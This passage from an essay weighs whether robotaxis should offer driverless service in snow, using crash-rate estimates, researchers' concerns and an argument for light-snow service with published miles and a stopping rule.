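The argument is weaker for snow than for driving in general. The model compares deploying cars early with waiting 20 years, whereas a robotaxi that pauses for snow is off the road for only a few weeks a year. If 200 cars drove 0.53 million miles in snow each winter, human drivers covering the same distance would have about 4 injury crashes, at 7.5 per million miles. Robotaxis would prevent about 3 of those crashes if their rate were a fifth as high, and add about 4 if it were twice as high. If those were the only two possibilities, driving in snow would reduce injury crashes on average only if the chance of the lower rate were at least 56%.

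The same advantage would prevent more crashes in a larger fleet, about 320 injury crashes each winter with 20,000 cars in snowy cities, so proving it a year sooner would be very valuable. The best argument for starting winter service is therefore that it would provide the evidence sooner.

People who want to wait also have good reasons. Pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to be part of the test, and a slide on ice gives them little time to get out of the way. Morteza Lahijanian, a University of Colorado Boulder researcher who develops algorithms for autonomous systems, told The Denver Gazette in 2025 that he wanted more testing and wondered how the cars would read snow-covered signs or cope with hail that damages their roof sensors. RAND's researchers also worried that one bad crash could set off a backlash and stall the whole industry, which could lead to more deaths than a delay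 would. Kalra thought the right answer was probably somewhere between releasing cars that are barely better than average and waiting until they are nearly perfect.

Waiting only helps if evidence builds up in the meantime. Supervised miles in Minneapolis could provide much of the evidence that Denver's dry winter didn't, but they can't replace the first driverless miles. A regulator that required an injury comparison before allowing any driverless miles would never get one, and a serious-injury comparison would take decades even after service began.

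It seems more reasonable to allow driverless service in light snow once evidence from track tests, simulation and supervised driving supports it, with the operator publishing its snow miles and following a rule for stopping service that limits the harm if the evidence turns out to be wrong. Service in heavy snow and ice should wait for the injury results from light snow, as should any claim that the cars are safer than human drivers in winter.
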